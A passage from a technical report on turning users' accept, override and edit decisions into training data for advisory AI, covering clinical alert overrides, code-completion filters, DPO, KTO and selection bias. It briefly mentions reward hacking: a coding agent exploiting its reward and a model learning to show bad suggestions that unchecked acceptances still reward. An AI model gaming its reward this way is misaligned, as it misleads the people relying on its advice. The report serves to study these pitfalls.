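Harm from overrides is also rare. Wong, Amato and Seger (2017) reviewed more than 47,000 overridden alerts in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* and identified seven adverse drug events. Légat and colleagues found that harm was infrequent after allergy alerts were overridden. Outcomes can help identify which kinds of override are dangerous, but not whether most individual overrides were right.

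### The objection from hindsight

A doctor could fairly object that the reviewers had plenty of time, knew how things turned out and saw only the chart. Relying on the chart can bias the results in either direction. If the patient told the doctor something that nobody wrote down, a sensible override looks careless. But reviewers who accept "will monitor" as a good reason may approve an override when no monitoring followed, and Slight and colleagues found that it often didn't.

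Written criteria reduce hindsight bias but don't eliminate it. "Inaccurate warning" classed a decision to continue a patient's home medicine as inappropriate if the chart recorded a possible adverse reaction during the hospital stay. If the reaction came after that decision, the prescriber could not have known about it.

In the high-dose study, 10 of the 11 adverse events followed overrides that reviewers had judged appropriate, and those who assessed the harm did not know the reviewers' verdicts. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have judged overrides simply by whether harm followed. Interviewing prescribers soon after the decision, as Bell and colleagues did, would recover some of the missing reasoning but would be hard to do for thousands of alerts. The verdicts are probably good enough to compare groups of overrides, but much less reliable for a single disputed case.

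### What stated reasons add

Prescribers gave a reason for only 22.9% of the overrides in the high-dose study, and more than half of those reasons were "Will monitor", which doesn't show whether the alert was correct. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found that many of the available reasons were that the alert was inaccurate. With others, the prescriber deferred to another party, who often could not see the reason.

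"Inaccurate warning" is potentially the most useful override reason for a developer because it directly disputes the advice. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* found that prescribers in intensive care units chose it for only 268 of 26,501 overrides, and that only 22 of 493 prescribers used it. Reviewers applied strict criteria to the 93 of these overrides that concerned allergies, doses or interactions. They judged that the prescribers were right to override in 40 of 48 allergy cases and 21 of 30 dose cases, but in none of the 15 interaction cases. The reason was therefore fairly good evidence that an allergy override was justified but, at least under those criteria, no use for judging interaction overrides.

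Some of the allergy complaints were about specific faults, such as an alert that matched a recorded heparin allergy to an order for potassium chloride because both entries contained ordinary saline. Staff corrected the allergy record during the patient's stay in intensive care in only one of the 48 cases. An uncorrected entry can trigger the same false alert again, so one mistake in a record may appear in the log as several independent objections.

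Hospitals also word their reasons differently, which makes it hard to pool their data. For the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, collected reasons from 30 articles and another 150 from six health systems and software developers. They sorted them into six groups:

- the advice doesn't apply to the patient;
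- it arrives in the wrong context;
- the evidence behind it is faulty;
- the recipient worries about the health outcome;
- it conflicts with the patient's preferences or values;
- it is inconvenient or not feasible.

Only the third is plainly an objection to the recommendation in general. The first may mean that the rule is sound but the patient's data are wrong.

These categories were too abstract for an alert window. *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for the agency, proposed short wordings for all 28 subcategories and ways to store them as standard codes. Hospitals have not yet piloted them. Shared codes would let researchers compare hospitals, though a hurried doctor could still pick the first reason listed.

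### Overrides as a fault detector

Overrides can be useful even when they are poor labels, because a sudden change in them may reveal a broken alert. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff in Mayo Clinic hospitals between January and June 2023. They left out drug interaction and allergy alerts. Eleven of these alerts produced nearly half of all overrides.

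Eight of the 11 alerts fired at a steady rate, and three became sharply more frequent during the period. The override rate was about 95% in both groups, so it could not be used to tell them apart. The rate for the remaining alerts was 75%. The researchers found the rising alerts by plotting daily counts and looking for points where the frequency at least doubled or halved.

One of the three alerts warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site, and it came to account for almost 10% of overridden alerts. A panel of more than 30 experts didn't recognise the alert. A technical group then checked how it worked and found no logical errors and no recent changes.

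Interviews with clinical staff provided the explanation. Mayo Clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time. The alert began as a surveillance tool for infection control administrators, and a later modification made it interrupt nurses and other clinicians too. Bedside nurses, many of them new to the role, felt this surveillance was not their job. The researchers recommended sending the alert silently, and only to the administrators.

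The overrides reflected a real problem, but they did not show that the isolation advice was wrong. A system trained to avoid overrides could have learned to stop flagging these patients. The steady alerts had similar problems. The one with the most overrides reminded doctors to verify a patient's medicines, and it could fire simply because a doctor had opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

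Free-text comments can shorten such an investigation. The "Not PCP" comments in the study by Samal and colleagues, for example, identified the fault directly.

### Which overrides can serve as labels

Overrides are most useful when a developer can check them against the patient's record. In the "Inaccurate warning" study, 30 of the 40 appropriate allergy overrides concerned patients who had already tolerated the drug. If the chart confirms this, the developer can label the alert as unhelpful without relying on the doctor's override alone. The same reasoning is riskier for drug interaction alerts. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reports that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had received the drug before, but past use doesn't rule out harm that builds up slowly or appears when the patient's condition changes.

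Overrides can also serve as labels for a whole rule when reviewers have checked a sample and found nearly all of them appropriate, as with the alerts about continuous infusions. Overrides with no reason, or with only "will monitor", should not count against the advice on their own. Overrides of interaction and kidney alerts should not count against it either, unless a local review supports them. Complaints about when the alert appeared or who received it are evidence about its delivery, not its content.

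About 100 randomly chosen overrides of one alert type are enough for a local review to estimate, to within ten percentage points, what share were appropriate. Reviewers should also check a sample of acceptances and see whether the doctor later placed the same order again.

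## Turning accepts, rejections and edits into training

A developer who knows which logged decisions to trust can use them in four main ways: to hide advice that users would probably reject, to reward the adviser for advice they accept, to train it to prefer users' corrections to its own output, or to learn whose decisions should count most. Hiding advice takes the least work because it leaves the adviser unchanged.

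### Predicting acceptance and hiding the rest

A filter estimates the probability that a person will accept a piece of advice, based on the case, the person and usually the advice itself. The software then hides any advice whose probability is below a chosen threshold. Jackson and colleagues describe an early example, which Parth Thakkar discovered in Copilot in 2022. This filter combined 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, into a score that probably estimated the chance of acceptance. Copilot showed nothing if the score was under 15%.

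Poly, Islam and colleagues, whose group also reviewed studies of overridden alerts in 2020, built an alert filter for a teaching hospital in Taiwan. In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (2020), they trained five kinds of model on 6,453 alerts from ten months of prescribing. The inputs were the patient's gender, the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the physician's identity. The best model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.94, meaning it ranked a random accepted alert above a random rejected one 94% of the time. Its accuracy is given as 85% in the abstract and 88.5% in the results table, but calculating it from the table's other figures gives 85.5%.

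Physicians had accepted 17.6% of the alerts that the model expected them to reject. Poly and colleagues propose hiding all alerts that the model expects physicians to reject, or showing them without interrupting, and emailing each physician a weekly report. The email would slightly limit the harm from hiding an alert the physician would have accepted, but by then the patient may have been taking the drug for days. Poly and colleagues had not yet tried the filter in practice.

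*When to Show a Suggestion?*, by Hussein Mozannar, Eric Horvitz and two colleagues, starts from the programmer's time. Checking a suggestion takes time whether or not the programmer accepts it, and only an acceptance can save any. Under the paper's assumptions, a suggestion isn't worth showing if its chance of acceptance is below

(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

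Suppose a programmer needs 3 seconds to check a suggestion, never waits for one, and then spends 20 seconds writing the code after a rejection or 5 seconds fixing it after an acceptance. The threshold is 3/(20 − 5), or 20%. The researchers could not estimate these times well enough to use the formula, since their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time. They used fixed thresholds for the probability of acceptance instead.

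The data came from 535 Microsoft programmers working in Python, who accepted about a fifth of 168,807 suggestions over two weeks. The model correctly predicted whether a programmer would accept a suggestion 81.1% of the time, with an AUC of 0.78, when tested on programmers it had not seen in training. That accuracy is only 3.6 percentage points better than always predicting rejection, because programmers rejected 77.5% of the suggestions in the test data.

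The filter works in two stages to save computing. The first stage uses only the code and, if the prediction is clear enough, the filter decides before Copilot generates anything. Otherwise, Copilot generates the suggestion and the second stage uses it to make a new prediction. In one setting, the filter would have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%, and Copilot would not have needed to generate about half of the hidden suggestions. The second stage alone could have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

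The researchers calculate that this more aggressive setting would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they expect this to be an overestimate. It is too high partly because of an error in their formula. The filter would have hidden 4.6 accepted suggestions for every 100 shown, or about one in five of those that programmers had accepted, but the formula removes only 4.6% of the accepted ones. Correcting the error gives a rate of about 38%.

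Some of the prediction errors occur because the programmer's state of mind is missing from the log. In a smaller set of 1,096 suggestions, programmers had labelled what they were doing at each moment, and adding those labels raised prediction accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher accuracy of 97.3% for a new filter. The team used about 66,000 interactions, logged over six months from 113 developers at a large technology company, training on the earliest 80% and testing on the rest. The published precision and recall imply that developers accepted about 9.5% of the suggestions in the test data, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90.5% of the time. The company's existing filter scored 57.4%, and a language model given the same features scored 86.4%. On a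 test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the new filter scored 92.2%.

None of the filter's 12 inputs describes the suggestion itself. The two most useful are the code editor's version and the share of recent suggestions that the developer accepted. Editor versions matter because they correspond to versions of the underlying model, and developers accepted more suggestions in the older ones. Without the editor version, accuracy falls to 89.9%, slightly worse than always predicting rejection. So the filter mostly identifies who accepts suggestions and when, and it can't distinguish a good suggestion from a bad one shown to the same developer at the same moment.

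The last two columns of the table follow from the studies' published figures.

| Study | Logged decisions | Accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting the commoner response | Share of accepted advice that the filter would hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poly and colleagues | 6,453 | 85–89% | about 58% | 13% |
| *When to Show a Suggestion?* | 168,807 | 81.1% | 77.5% | 6% or 20%, depending on the setting |
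| Jiang and colleagues | 66,239 | 97.3% | about 90.5% | 14% |

Accuracy here means agreement with users, and none of the three studies checked whether the advice was correct. That matters most for safety alerts. In the outpatient study of kidney alerts, reviewers judged fewer than a third of the sampled overrides appropriate, so a filter that predicted those doctors' overrides perfectly would mostly have hidden alerts they should have followed. If the filter also uses each doctor's identity, it will hide the most alerts from the doctors who reject the most, whether or not they are right to. Doctors can't respond to hidden alerts, so the log won't show whether the filter was wrong to hide them.

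A hospital can also reduce alerts by making them more selective. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested MedGuard, a machine-learning system that flags prescriptions and suggests diagnoses that may be missing from the record. MedGuard flagged 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of that acceptance was due to the new design.

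### Rewarding the adviser for accepted advice

Jackson and colleagues considered adding a filter to Cursor Tab but decided to retrain the model so that it would stop producing bad suggestions. This kind of training changes the model's policy using a log of situations, what the model did in each, and the reward that followed.

Cursor's simplified reward is 0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection and 0 for showing nothing, so a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.15, while one with a 20% chance has an expected reward of −0.05. A developer can set any other threshold *t* by rewarding acceptances with 1 − *t* and rejections with −*t*. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model goes on to suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

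The training method, policy gradient, varies the model's actions at random and then makes those that earned a high reward more likely. The size of each adjustment depends on the reward and on how the model's parameters affect the probability of the chosen action. Averaged over many decisions, the adjustments move the parameters in the direction that raises the reward fastest, but only if the current model produced the actions.

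Training on data from an older model can move the current model towards worse suggestions. Suppose the model can show suggestion A, which users accept 55% of the time, or suggestion B, which they accept 45% of the time, with average rewards of 0.30 and 0.20. If the current model shows each half the time, the data push it towards A with a strength of 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 and towards B with a strength of 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, so it moves towards A. If the developer instead reuses a log from an earlier model that showed B 80% of the time, the push towards A is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 and the push towards B is 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16. The model then moves towards B, the worse suggestion, because the old model showed it more often. Developers can correct for this by reweighting old data, but not for suggestions that the old model never showed. Cursor avoids the problem by releasing each new version to users and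 collecting fresh decisions before the next training step.

The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer to dismiss. That compares well with the more aggressive Copilot filter, which would have lost a fifth of the accepted suggestions. But Jackson and colleagues don't report the acceptance rate itself, whether the accepted suggestions changed in length, or whether the code was correct.

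A similar change is possible without training on acceptances. GitHub used reinforcement learning for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict the programmer's next change to existing code. The reward comes from a large reasoning model that grades each suggested edit against written criteria, including how easy the change is to read. GitHub uses acceptance mainly to choose between finished models, by testing the most promising on a small share of real requests. Its May release showed 18.8% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 23.2% higher, and its November release showed 24.5% fewer, with a rate 26.5% higher. GitHub tested and turned down nearly thirty candidate models in the months before the November release, and choosing among that many partly by acceptance is still a weak form of optimising for it.

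The 25% threshold in Cursor's example is a choice, and research on typing suggests it is hard to derive from time alone. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) set the reward to the time a suggestion saves minus the time it takes to look at and read. They assumed that writing a character takes 521 milliseconds, reading one takes 40, and moving the eyes to the suggestion and back takes 60. With these figures, a five-letter suggestion breaks even at only about a 10% chance of acceptance.

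Chitnis and colleagues ran simulations with an idealised user who always accepted correct suggestions. Their best reinforcement learning method did no better than a fixed threshold on the language model's confidence (average rewards of 9.37 and 9.27, within the margin of error). They then timed nine people typing at a keyboard. A correct suggestion slowed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50, and the suggestion's length made no clear difference. With delays that short, the best threshold was zero, so the system should always show its top guess. They note that real users dislike constant suggestions, so a reward based on typing speed leaves out something people care about.

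Policy gradient reinforces anything that raises the reward, including unforeseen ways of avoiding a penalty, as Cursor later found with its coding agent Composer. If people accept half of all advice without checking it, the model also learns to show suggestions that everyone who checked them would reject, because these still earn 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25 on average.

### Building preference pairs from edits and rejections

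An edit records what the person wanted instead, which a reward for acceptance doesn't capture. Developers can turn the edit into a preference pair for that case, with the edited version marked as better than the original. A rejection yields a pair only if the log shows what the person did afterwards. Singh and colleagues also make pairs from acceptances by ranking the recommendation above whatever the clinician would have done without it. A log can't record that alternative, so someone has to assume it.

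The older way to train on pairs begins with a separate reward model that gives every answer a score *R*. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, write it out:

loss = −log σ(R(edited) − R(original))

σ is the logistic curve from the choice model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss is 0.31 if the edited version scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The developer then trains the adviser to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

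Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It compares how much the new model has changed the probability of each version since training began:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(new/old probability of edited) − log(new/old probability of original)])

In this formula, β is a setting chosen by the developer and is unrelated to a person's reliability. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the edited version four times as likely and the original half as likely. The bracket is then log 4 − log 0.5, or about 2.08, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.59. Because the formula uses only the difference, the loss also falls when both versions become less likely, as long as the original's probability falls by a larger factor. A model can therefore lower its loss without becoming more likely to write what the person wanted.

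Misra and colleagues compared DPO with supervised training, which treats the edited texts as examples to imitate. They simulated users who fixed every fault and users who fixed a random few, with 20,000 edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails for each kind of user. The test users always fixed every fault. The table shows how much editing the new outputs needed, relative to their length, so lower is better.

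| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

DPO depends less on how thorough the users were, because a partly corrected text is still better than the original even if it's a poor example to imitate. But for summaries with full edits, it did worse than no training. DPO and the combined-loss method also tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetition before measuring. The method in the last row hedges by trying each trained model on real requests and gradually favouring whichever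 needs the least editing. It wasn't the best option in any column, but its largest gap to the best option was smaller than any other method's, narrowly ahead of the combined-loss method.

Real edits are messier than these simulations. In *Editing with AI* (2025), an Indian study of doctors revising AI-drafted answers to patients, a few doctors admitted leaving small faults alone when a draft seemed good enough. When doctors strongly disagreed with a draft, they commonly deleted it and wrote a new answer. The resulting pair of draft and new answer contains dozens of differences and doesn't show which of them made the doctor start again.

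Models seem to learn more from comparing two versions of a text when the versions differ less. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they disliked and explained why. A model then rewrote those passages one at a time, so each version differed from the previous one in a single passage. Training on these pairs of successive versions worked better than training on ordinary comparisons of two answers or on complete rewrites. Users of an advisory system rarely explain their edits like this, but software could split a long edit into its separate changes.

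A more serious problem is that people's edits often add facts that the model had no way of knowing. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined notes from 30,000 medical encounters, which an AI product had drafted from recorded conversations and clinicians had then edited. It estimates that over 45% of the notes contained at least one addition that the model's input did not support, such as something the clinician had observed but not said aloud. These additions may well be true, but a model trained to reproduce them learns to state facts without evidence and will invent facts about later patients.

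The researchers could not release the real edits, so they tested the approach on 5,821 hospital stays from a public database. Three small language models drafted summaries of each stay, and a larger model revised the drafts to match what the patient's clinician had written. The researchers then trained each small model to imitate the revisions. The trained models' summaries covered more of what clinicians had included, but their factual accuracy fell. One model's accuracy score dropped from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

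Undoing the unsupported edits before training mostly solved the problem. Nurse practitioners compared summaries from the trained and untrained models for ten of the stays. In eight, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits produced a summary at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine. The sample was small, and the edits were partly artificial. For one of the models, the filter agreed with clinicians on whether the records supported an edit in only 78% of 150 checked cases. It still helped, which suggests that a rough filter is much better than none.

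Removing edits that seemed to reflect one clinician's personal style made two of the three models' summaries better supported, but they covered less of the clinicians' content. The filter that removed these edits agreed with experts on what counted as personal in only 13 of 25 cases.

Companies can also use DPO without user decisions. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, used it to train its code completion model. According to *Mellum* (2025), a language model scored several outputs for the same input, and those scores were used to form the preference pairs.

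### Learning from single approvals and rejections

Many logs contain only single suggestions that someone accepted or rejected, rather than pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which can learn from these single suggestions directly. It borrows from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and feel losses more strongly than gains.

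For each output, let *s* be the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and let *z* be the average of *s* over the outputs the new model would produce. *z* serves as the reference point. In a form equivalent to the one in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), the loss is

- for an accepted output, λ_D × [1 − σ(β(s − z))]
- for a rejected output, λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z − s))]

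Training therefore makes accepted outputs more likely than the reference point and rejected ones less likely. The developer can use the weights λ_D and λ_U to correct for an unbalanced log. If users accept one suggestion in five, making λ_D four times as large as λ_U gives the two groups equal total weight.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO by splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though its training data no longer showed which examples were paired. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples, which is encouraging for products whose users accept few suggestions.

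However, those labels came from people who had been asked to judge. In an advisory system's log, an acceptance may be unexamined, and a rejection may only mean that the user was busy. The two weights can correct for the number of acceptances, but not for how many of them reflect a judgment. The curve flattens at both ends, which offers some protection. When β(s − z) is −4, an accepted output moves the model about 14 times less than when β(s − z) is 0, so a few acceptances that contradict everything else in the log have little effect. This flattening can also make the model slow to learn from an unusual output that was right.

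### Weighting decisions by the person's capability

By default, all of these methods give a novice's decision the same weight as an expert's. Singh and colleagues propose estimating each clinician's capability in each area of medicine as a number κ between 0 and 1, and weighting that clinician's decisions by β₀ + β₁κ. Both constants are positive, so even the least capable clinicians have some influence.

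The input is a log of decisions that identifies the clinician, and the output is two models, one of how good each action is and one of how capable each clinician is. Neither is known at the start, so training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the reward model fixed and estimate each clinician's capability from how well the reward model predicts that clinician's decisions.
2. Hold the capability estimates fixed and update the reward model, giving more weight to the decisions of capable clinicians.

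The paper's main example is the heart failure drug that inexperienced clinicians hesitate to start. Of 50 clinicians, 35 have a capability of about 0.2 and override the recommendation, while the other 15 are highly capable and accept it. Equal weights would teach the system to stop recommending the drug. If the 15 have a capability of 0.9 and the weights are counted as votes, then with β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1 the overrides get 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 votes and the acceptances get 15 × 1.0 = 15, so the system keeps the right recommendation. Raising β₀ to 0.5 makes the overrides win by 24.5 to 21. The method can prevent suppression bias only if the developer chooses suitable constants, and the paper doesn't give values for them.

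The method also needs a roughly correct reward model to start from. The first step rates clinicians as more capable the more their decisions agree with the reward model. If the model's initial predictions match the decisions of the 35 who override, the first step will rate them as capable and the 15 experts as unreliable, and the second step will strengthen the mistake. Singh and colleagues warn that this circularity could lead the two models to settle on a bias shared among clinicians. They suggest basing the initial capability estimates on credentials, specialty and years of experience, but they also plan to weight all overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks, when the majority could pull the reward model towards its own decisions.

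A clinician who accepts nearly everything creates a similar problem. A reward model that favours the system's current advice will predict her decisions almost perfectly and so rate her as highly capable. The paper concedes that the system can detect such a clinician only after enough outcomes are known, and that until then her acceptances count as much as informed ones.

To break the circularity, the developer tests the trained models against patients' outcomes in cases the models have not seen, checking whether the actions they rank highest were associated with better results. If those patients did worse, the developer discards the models and starts again with stronger assumptions about who is capable. The developer never uses these outcomes in training, so they remain a separate test.

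The test can mislead if the comparison behind it is poor. A patient who goes to hospital after a referral might have gone anyway, and doctors may refer sicker patients more often. Singh and colleagues say developers need statistical methods to estimate cause and effect from such records, but the paper doesn't develop any. Some outcomes are also missing, for example when a patient changes insurer or gets worse slowly without going to hospital. If the most capable clinicians share a bad habit, the weighting also makes the system learn it faster.

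Staff of the company Altitude wrote the paper. They report no validation yet but say it is under way. The examples with 50 clinicians are illustrations, so nobody has shown that the alternating steps recover the right recommendation from a real log. They suggest that developers who can't build the full system weight overrides by a simple stand-in for capability, such as experience, and watch whether the recommendations drift towards easier actions.

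## Selection bias: feedback exists only for advice that was shown and examined

A log of accept and override decisions covers only some of the cases an advisory system handles. If the missing cases differ systematically from the recorded ones, a developer who trains on the log will draw false conclusions about the full set of cases. Statisticians call this error selection bias.

### Where feedback gets lost

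Advice can yield useful feedback only if the system shows it, the person examines it, and someone observes how the case turned out.

| What has to happen | How it fails in a hospital | How it fails in a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The system shows the advice | The hospital switches off an alert about mild drug interactions, so no doctor can accept or override it | A film never reaches the homepage of a viewer who would have liked it |
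| The person examines the advice | A doctor closes the alert window without reading it | A shopper clicks the second search result and never scrolls down to the ninth |
| Someone observes the outcome | A doctor overrides advice to order a scan, so nobody learns what the scan would have found | A viewer skips a film and can't say whether it was any good |

Developers can best address selection at the display step, because their software selects which advice to show and can record the probability of showing it. Hardly any logs record whether the person examined the advice. Missing outcomes are the hardest gap to deal with, because the person's decision often determines whether there is an outcome to observe.

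### Weighting decisions by their propensity

Suppose a system handles 500 routine and 500 difficult cases. It shows its advice in 90% of the routine cases but 10% of the difficult ones. Users accept 80% of the advice they see in routine cases and 30% in difficult ones. The log holds 450 routine decisions with 360 acceptances, and 50 difficult decisions with 15 acceptances. The raw acceptance rate is 375 out of 500, or 75%. If the system had shown its advice every time, users would have accepted it in 400 routine and 150 difficult cases, so the true rate is 55%.

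Inverse propensity weighting corrects the raw figure by giving more weight to the kinds of case that the log underrepresents. The propensity is the probability that the system shows a given recommendation in a given case. The method divides each acceptance by its propensity, so an acceptance counts as 1/0.9 (about 1.11) in a routine case and 1/0.1 (10) in a difficult one. The total is 360/0.9 + 15/0.1 = 400 + 150 = 550 acceptances in 1,000 cases, which matches the true rate of 55%.

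To see why this works in general, let *y* be 1 if the person would accept the advice in a case and 0 otherwise, let *p* be the propensity, and let *N* be the number of cases. The estimate is

(1/*N*) × the sum of *y*/*p* over the cases where the system showed its advice

A case enters the sum with probability *p* and adds *y*/*p* when it does, so its average contribution over many possible logs is *p* × *y*/*p* = *y*. The estimate therefore equals the true rate on average. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) gives this proof for recommender systems and applies it to other averages, such as the error in predicted ratings.

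The proof assumes that the propensities account for every factor that affects both whether advice is shown and whether users accept it. Suppose the system shows advice only in the 10% of difficult cases where it is most confident, and users are also most willing to accept advice in those cases. The 30% acceptance rate is then too high for the other difficult cases, which makes the weighted estimate too high. Developers can prevent this bias by having the software decide at random, with known probabilities, whether to show advice. Otherwise, they have to estimate the propensities from whatever data were logged.

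### Large weights and zero propensities

In the example, one more acceptance in a difficult case raises the estimate by a percentage point, while one more in a routine case raises it by about a tenth of a point. Random variation in which cases the system shows gives the estimate a standard deviation of 3.7 points, and the difficult cases account for 97% of the variance.

The problem gets much worse if the system shows its advice in only 1% of difficult cases. The log then holds about five decisions from difficult cases, so each acceptance in those cases moves the estimate by ten points, and the standard deviation rises to 12.2 points. About 22% of the time, the log would contain no accepted advice in difficult cases, and the estimate would be near 40%.

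One remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum for the propensities used in the weights. With a minimum of 2%, each difficult acceptance counts as 50 instead of 100. The estimate now averages 47.5%, which is 7.5 points too low, but its standard deviation halves to 6.1 points. The typical error, which combines the bias and the standard deviation, falls from 12.2 points to 9.7. Clipping does not always help enough to justify the bias. In the original example, where the system shows 10% of difficult advice, a minimum of 20% would cause the same 7.5-point bias but reduce the standard deviation by less than two points.

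Schnabel and colleagues also test a self-normalised version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. If chance puts too many difficult cases in the log, the divisor grows too, which often makes the estimate more stable but introduces a small bias.

Doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts acceptance in every case, including those where the system showed nothing. The developer averages the predictions, then corrects them using the weighted prediction errors from the cases in the log. Suppose the model predicts 80% acceptance in routine cases and 50% in difficult ones, for an average of 65%. For the 50 difficult cases in the log, the predicted rate gives 25 acceptances, but there were only 15. The shortfall of 10 counts as 100 after weighting, which lowers the estimate by ten points to the correct 55%.

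The method also works if the predictions are right and the propensities are wrong. A developer who wrongly assumed a propensity of 50% everywhere would get 75% from weighting alone. With correct predictions of 80% and 30%, the prediction errors in the log cancel out on average, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If both are wrong, the estimate may be biased.

None of these methods can make up for a propensity of zero. If the system never shows its advice in difficult cases, the log contains only routine decisions, with an acceptance rate of 80%. The rate over all 1,000 cases could be anywhere from 40%, if users would reject all the advice in difficult cases, to 90%, if they would accept all of it. A doubly robust estimator still produces a single figure, but for the difficult cases it relies entirely on the model's untested predictions.

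### Ratings that people chose to give

People mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so whether a rating is missing depends partly on what the rating would have been. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". To measure the effect, Schnabel and colleagues filled in a complete table of ratings for 944 users and 1,683 films, then hid about 95% of the ratings, low ones more often than high ones.

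They used the table to score two deliberately flawed sets of predictions. The first predicted five stars for some films that users would have given one star, and the second predicted five stars for an equal number of films that users would have given four. The first set's true average error was 0.102 stars, about four times the second's 0.026. But the visible ratings alone gave an error of only 0.011 for the first set and 0.173 for the second. One-star ratings were so rare in the visible data that the first set's mistakes barely affected its average. Weighting recovered both true errors to three decimal places, though the researchers knew the exact propensities in this test.

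They also trained on real ratings. Yahoo had collected over 300,000 ratings of songs that users chose themselves, and separately asked 5,400 users to rate ten songs picked at random. A model that weighted the self-chosen ratings in training predicted the random ones with a mean squared error of 0.989, compared with 1.891 for the same kind of model without weights. In a second test, 290 online workers each rated 24 coats they had looked at in a mock shop and 16 picked at random. Weighting reduced the error by only 9%, from 1.202 to 1.093.

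The difference between the two tests may partly reflect how the researchers estimated the propensities. For the songs, they used 5% of the random ratings to estimate how common each rating would be if people rated everything. The unweighted model did not use this information. For the coats, they had to rely on facts such as the worker's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat. A few thousand randomly chosen cases may therefore help a developer a lot, even one who already has a much larger biased log.

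### Clicks near the top of the page

Search engines lose most of their feedback because users don't examine many of the results they are shown. Users look at the first result far more often than the tenth, so the tenth gets fewer clicks even if it is just as relevant. A model trained on raw clicks therefore partly learns to reproduce the old order. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) correct for this by weighting each click by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that a user examines that position. If users examine the tenth position 10% as often as the first, a click there counts ten times as much. The method doesn't have to guess whether unclicked results are relevant, because it scores a ranking only by the positions of the relevant results.

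The examination probabilities come from a small experiment in which the software, for some searches, swaps the top result with one from a random lower position. The result is the same in both positions, so the drop in its click rate shows how much less often people look at the lower one. Joachims and colleagues ran these swaps for seven days on a live search engine for scientific articles and estimated that users examined the least-viewed of the top 21 positions about 12% as often as the first.

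They then trained two models on 21 days of ordinary clicks, one with weights and one without. The correction used a single number per position. To compare two rankings, they mixed the results of both in one list and counted which ranking's results got more clicks. Against the engine's hand-tuned ranking, the weighted model won 87 searches, lost 48 and tied 83. Against the unweighted model, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102.

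In their simulations, the unweighted model did better with few clicks, because large weights made the weighted model unstable. Clipping reduced this instability. With more clicks, the weighted model kept improving while the unweighted one hardly changed, because more data can't remove a bias that affects all of it. Overestimating small propensities did little damage, but underestimating them could be harmful. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018) reports a similar advantage for weighted models at eBay, though only on past data.

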